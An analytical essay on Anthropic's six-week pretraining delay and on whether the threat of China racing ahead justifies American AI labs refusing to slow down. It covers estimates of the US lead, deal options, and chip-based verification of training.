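Anthropic's delay should be better evidence because nothing forced the company to make it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) drew the same contrast between the two companies. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News. A company that expects its value to jump when it announces a delay may announce one whether or not it cares about safety.

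One day's trading is poor evidence of what the delay cost. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only 11 days and had dipped below their original price of $83 the week before. Nolan reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Investors may have bought shares because of those rumours, or because they thought only a company with a comfortable lead would choose to wait. Anthropic could not have counted on any of this when it decided to delay. It had already raised $81 billion by selling shares when it announced the delay, so the announcement did not help sell them.

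Some observers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check what it planned to train in November and what its computers are doing instead.

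Rivals did not match either company's delays while they lasted. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI published proposals but did not announce a new pause. A company would be expected to act this way if it saw a rival's delay as a chance to gain ground, but also if it could not verify the delay.

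The delays may have partly cancelled out. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days and Anthropic's delay to at least 42, so if each day of delay set the two companies back equally, Anthropic lost only about 17 days relative to OpenAI. This comparison is very rough because the pauses stopped different kinds of work, but it suggests that Anthropic could slow down in November and lose less ground to OpenAI than it would have in August, when OpenAI had not yet lost any time.

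How much the delay sets Anthropic back will depend on what happens before pretraining begins. If a rival releases a much better model in December and Anthropic still extends the delay beyond January, the extension will be far more convincing than the original six-week delay.

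## The argument that China would not slow down

If Congress made every American developer wait as Anthropic did, none would lose ground to another, but Chinese developers could keep going. Amodei had raised this objection in January 2026, eight months before he called for a slower pace. *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If all companies in democratic countries held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He thought AI was worth too much to armies and economies for those countries to be persuaded to stop, and that nobody could force them. He worried most about China, which he considered second only to the United States in AI and the most likely to overtake it,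 as Axios reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a shorter version of this argument on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, in remarks quoted by Curi and colleagues. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

The argument has three premises: China is close enough to overtake the US, it would not stop even if the US did, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra danger of racing.

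### How far behind China is

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put China six to nine months behind. In July, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated the gap at six to eight months in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach nine months.

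*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, measured the gap in performance and put it at around 3%, the smallest on record. This doesn't contradict the other estimates. If the best American model scores 80 on a test, a model 3% worse scores 77.6. If the best score rises by 0.4 points a month, the weaker model is six months behind.

The model that alarmed Americans most was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and later that month made available for anyone to download. Moonshot said it performed about as well as the best American models, such as Claude Fable. According to McGuire, British and American government testers judged it about six months behind in hacking. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. But McGuire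 pointed out that Moonshot charged more for it than Anthropic and OpenAI did for some versions of their flagship models.

K3 also shows how much Chinese developers rely on American technology. The White House said Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, using data taken from American labs through distillation. In distillation, a developer queries a stronger model, sometimes millions of times, and trains its own model on the answers. American labs distill their own models, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling them.

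McGuire noted that K3 often calls itself Claude and that its writing resembles Claude Fable's. This may be a sign of copying, but a model can also pick up such habits from the many texts by Claude on the internet. Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3, so any large-scale copying probably relied partly on older models.

It is less clear how much distillation has helped China keep up. According to McGuire, the White House and all three leading American labs have accused China of distillation on a massive scale. He thought distillation let a company skip a significant part of training, but not all of it.

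The effect of a US slowdown depends partly on where China's progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguished the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Suppose the US is nine months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If the US halves its speed and China doesn't slow at all, China catches up after 18 months. But if 40% of China's progress comes from copying new American models, and the rate of that progress also halves, China's overall speed falls by a fifth and it needs 30 months to catch up.

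Theft could erase the lead much sooner. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) called the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it. This weakens the case for racing, because an American lab with poor security would also speed up China. A slower pace would give labs time to improve their security.

Parrack thought the more important American advantage was computing power. The US has about nine times as much as China. He estimated that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. The American lab could therefore match its rival's pace with about 29% of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

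But Parrack considered the objection that China could pool its resources, which would change the comparison. Four such Chinese labs working together would have slightly more computing power than any one American lab. Export controls could also fail. For now, China's own chips are far from filling the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that China's Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

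In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argued that people who expect China to win if the US slows down misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

### Would China refuse to slow down?

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The essay had also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting that he would eventually need China's cooperation.

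*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, examined Anthropic's June proposal for a verified slowdown. The researchers suspected that the company's coming share sale was part of the motive and noted that Anthropic had made no clear commitment to slow down itself. They thought a pause would need both the US and China, but that no state was inclined to limit its own capabilities voluntarily. Much of their evidence concerned the US, where the White House had just chosen voluntary partnerships with AI companies over mandatory approval of models, and the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks. They therefore doubted that the US would stop, much as Bessent doubted that China would.

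Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he slowed his work, other companies' models would improve anyway and still end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. Liu was speaking for himself, so his post is not evidence of DeepSeek's policy.

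China's president, Xi Jinping, sounded more open to restraint than Donald Trump did when they met in Washington in late September. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Neither government promised to slow down, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned talks on AI for November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

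All this makes it likely that China would keep going if the US slowed down alone, especially if the US also kept restricting China's access to chips. It is much weaker evidence that China would refuse an enforceable deal that slowed both countries. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both players gain from a deal that binds them both. But the terms would matter. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China would not accept a deal that left it permanently in second place.

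### Would a Chinese lead be worse than racing?

Amodei fears that authoritarian countries with better AI could subjugate democratic ones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but called the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asked how a slightly better model would result in military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he asked, why should anyone assume the US would still control it?

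Whether to slow down depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of losing control from 10% to 8% but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 13%. If these are separate outcomes, slowing down is worthwhile only if a Chinese lead is less than two thirds as bad as losing control. Someone who agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter if China led would probably race.

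But if a shorter slowdown brought the same safety benefit and raised China's chances by only one percentage point, it would be worthwhile unless a Chinese lead were more than twice as bad as losing control. Even someone very afraid of China should therefore accept some delay if it makes AI safer and hardly affects who wins.

### The lead as a budget

In January, Amodei proposed using chip controls to slow authoritarian countries for a few years. This would give democratic countries a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. The table shows how much of the American lead would remain after various slowdowns if China carried on at the current pace.

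| What every American lab does | Lead left if China is six months behind | Lead left if China is nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for six weeks | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Works at half speed for six months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Works at half speed for a year | None | 3 months |
| Stops for a year | China leads by 6 months | China leads by 3 months |

A complete stop of six weeks would use about a sixth of a nine-month lead. Anthropic's six-week delay uses much less, because other American labs carried on and Anthropic postponed only pretraining. Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or about 1% of the lead.

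The China argument therefore leaves room for a short delay. It justifies maximum speed only if even the first week of delay would do more harm than good. That might be true if China were only days behind, but hardly if it is six months behind. A lead doesn't make a country's AI any safer unless the country uses some of it to work on safety. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the further ahead a leader is, the more precautions it can take and still win, even if its rival thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster.

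It would be unwise to use up the whole estimated lead by slowing down, since the estimates may be wrong. If China were only three months behind, a six-week stop would use almost half the lead. However, Parrack pointed out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall.

A nine-month lead over China is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September before AI reaches critical capabilities. If the US delayed those capabilities by a year, China would reach them three months before the US did. To gain a year and stay ahead, the US would have to slow China as well, either by restricting its access to technology or by making a deal.

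### Race, restrict or negotiate

Bessent holds that the US should race to keep its lead. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump on this in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Racing avoids relying on China's promises, but it uses none of the lead for safety and gives China a reason to hurry too.

Amodei wants to slow down at home while restricting China's access to chips. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power. In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted the US to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The controls might enlarge the budget, but they also make China more suspicious of offers to cooperate. If the White House is right about the chips in Thailand, K3 is evidence that chips are getting past the controls.

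The AI Futures Project would pause and negotiate first. Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then he would go as slowly as possible without losing while trying to slow China down.

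Lifland's plan is the only one of the three that tests whether China would refuse a deal. But if China continues, each month of a complete pause shortens the US lead by a month, so the US would need to set a limit in advance. With a nine-month lead, it could negotiate for three months and still be six months ahead. Goldstein and Salib would put more pressure on China by threatening to hold it back ("throttling") unless it agreed to a mutual deal.

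### How to check that China had stopped

A deal is worth little if either country can cheat unnoticed. The Fudan researchers agreed with Anthropic that AI training is easier to hide than a missile silo, and added that better training methods are also hard to detect from outside. AI also changes within weeks or months, so it might advance several generations before negotiators finished a treaty. And no deal could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI.

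The last objection matters less for the most capable models. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised processors to train GPT-6 Astra, a number few start-ups or universities could match. Inspectors could therefore focus on large collections of chips.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were training, and developers would keep records showing how they had trained it. Inspectors would compare the copies with the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

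Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has 10 million registered chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a banned training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, and any chip used in the run would reveal it, their chance of catching the country is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

But no number of these inspections would find a run on unregistered chips, or on chips in a country outside the deal. Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand shows why the tracking would have to be international.

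Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could detect advances that can't be found by counting chips, such as a better training method. But it would be hard to place American evaluators in Chinese labs, or Chinese evaluators in American labs, because they would see secrets that could help their own country. A cap on the computing power used for AI research, which Lifland prefers, might require fewer evaluators, but inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary customer use.

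### Would American labs slow if China did?

The closest rival of a leading American lab is usually another American lab. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic, and both would have to worry about Google. Competition with China also doesn't explain why OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, described the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He added that the stock market pushes them to keep going, and AI shares fell after the executives called for a slower pace in September. A Chinese slowdown would not resolve the dilemma or remove the pressure from the stock market.

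If China verifiably stopped, the US government would find it much easier to act. A law that slowed every American lab equally would stop them from overtaking one another, and the US would not lose its lead. A company that had cited China as its reason for racing would then have no reason to oppose such a law. If it lobbied against the law anyway, it was probably racing for other reasons.
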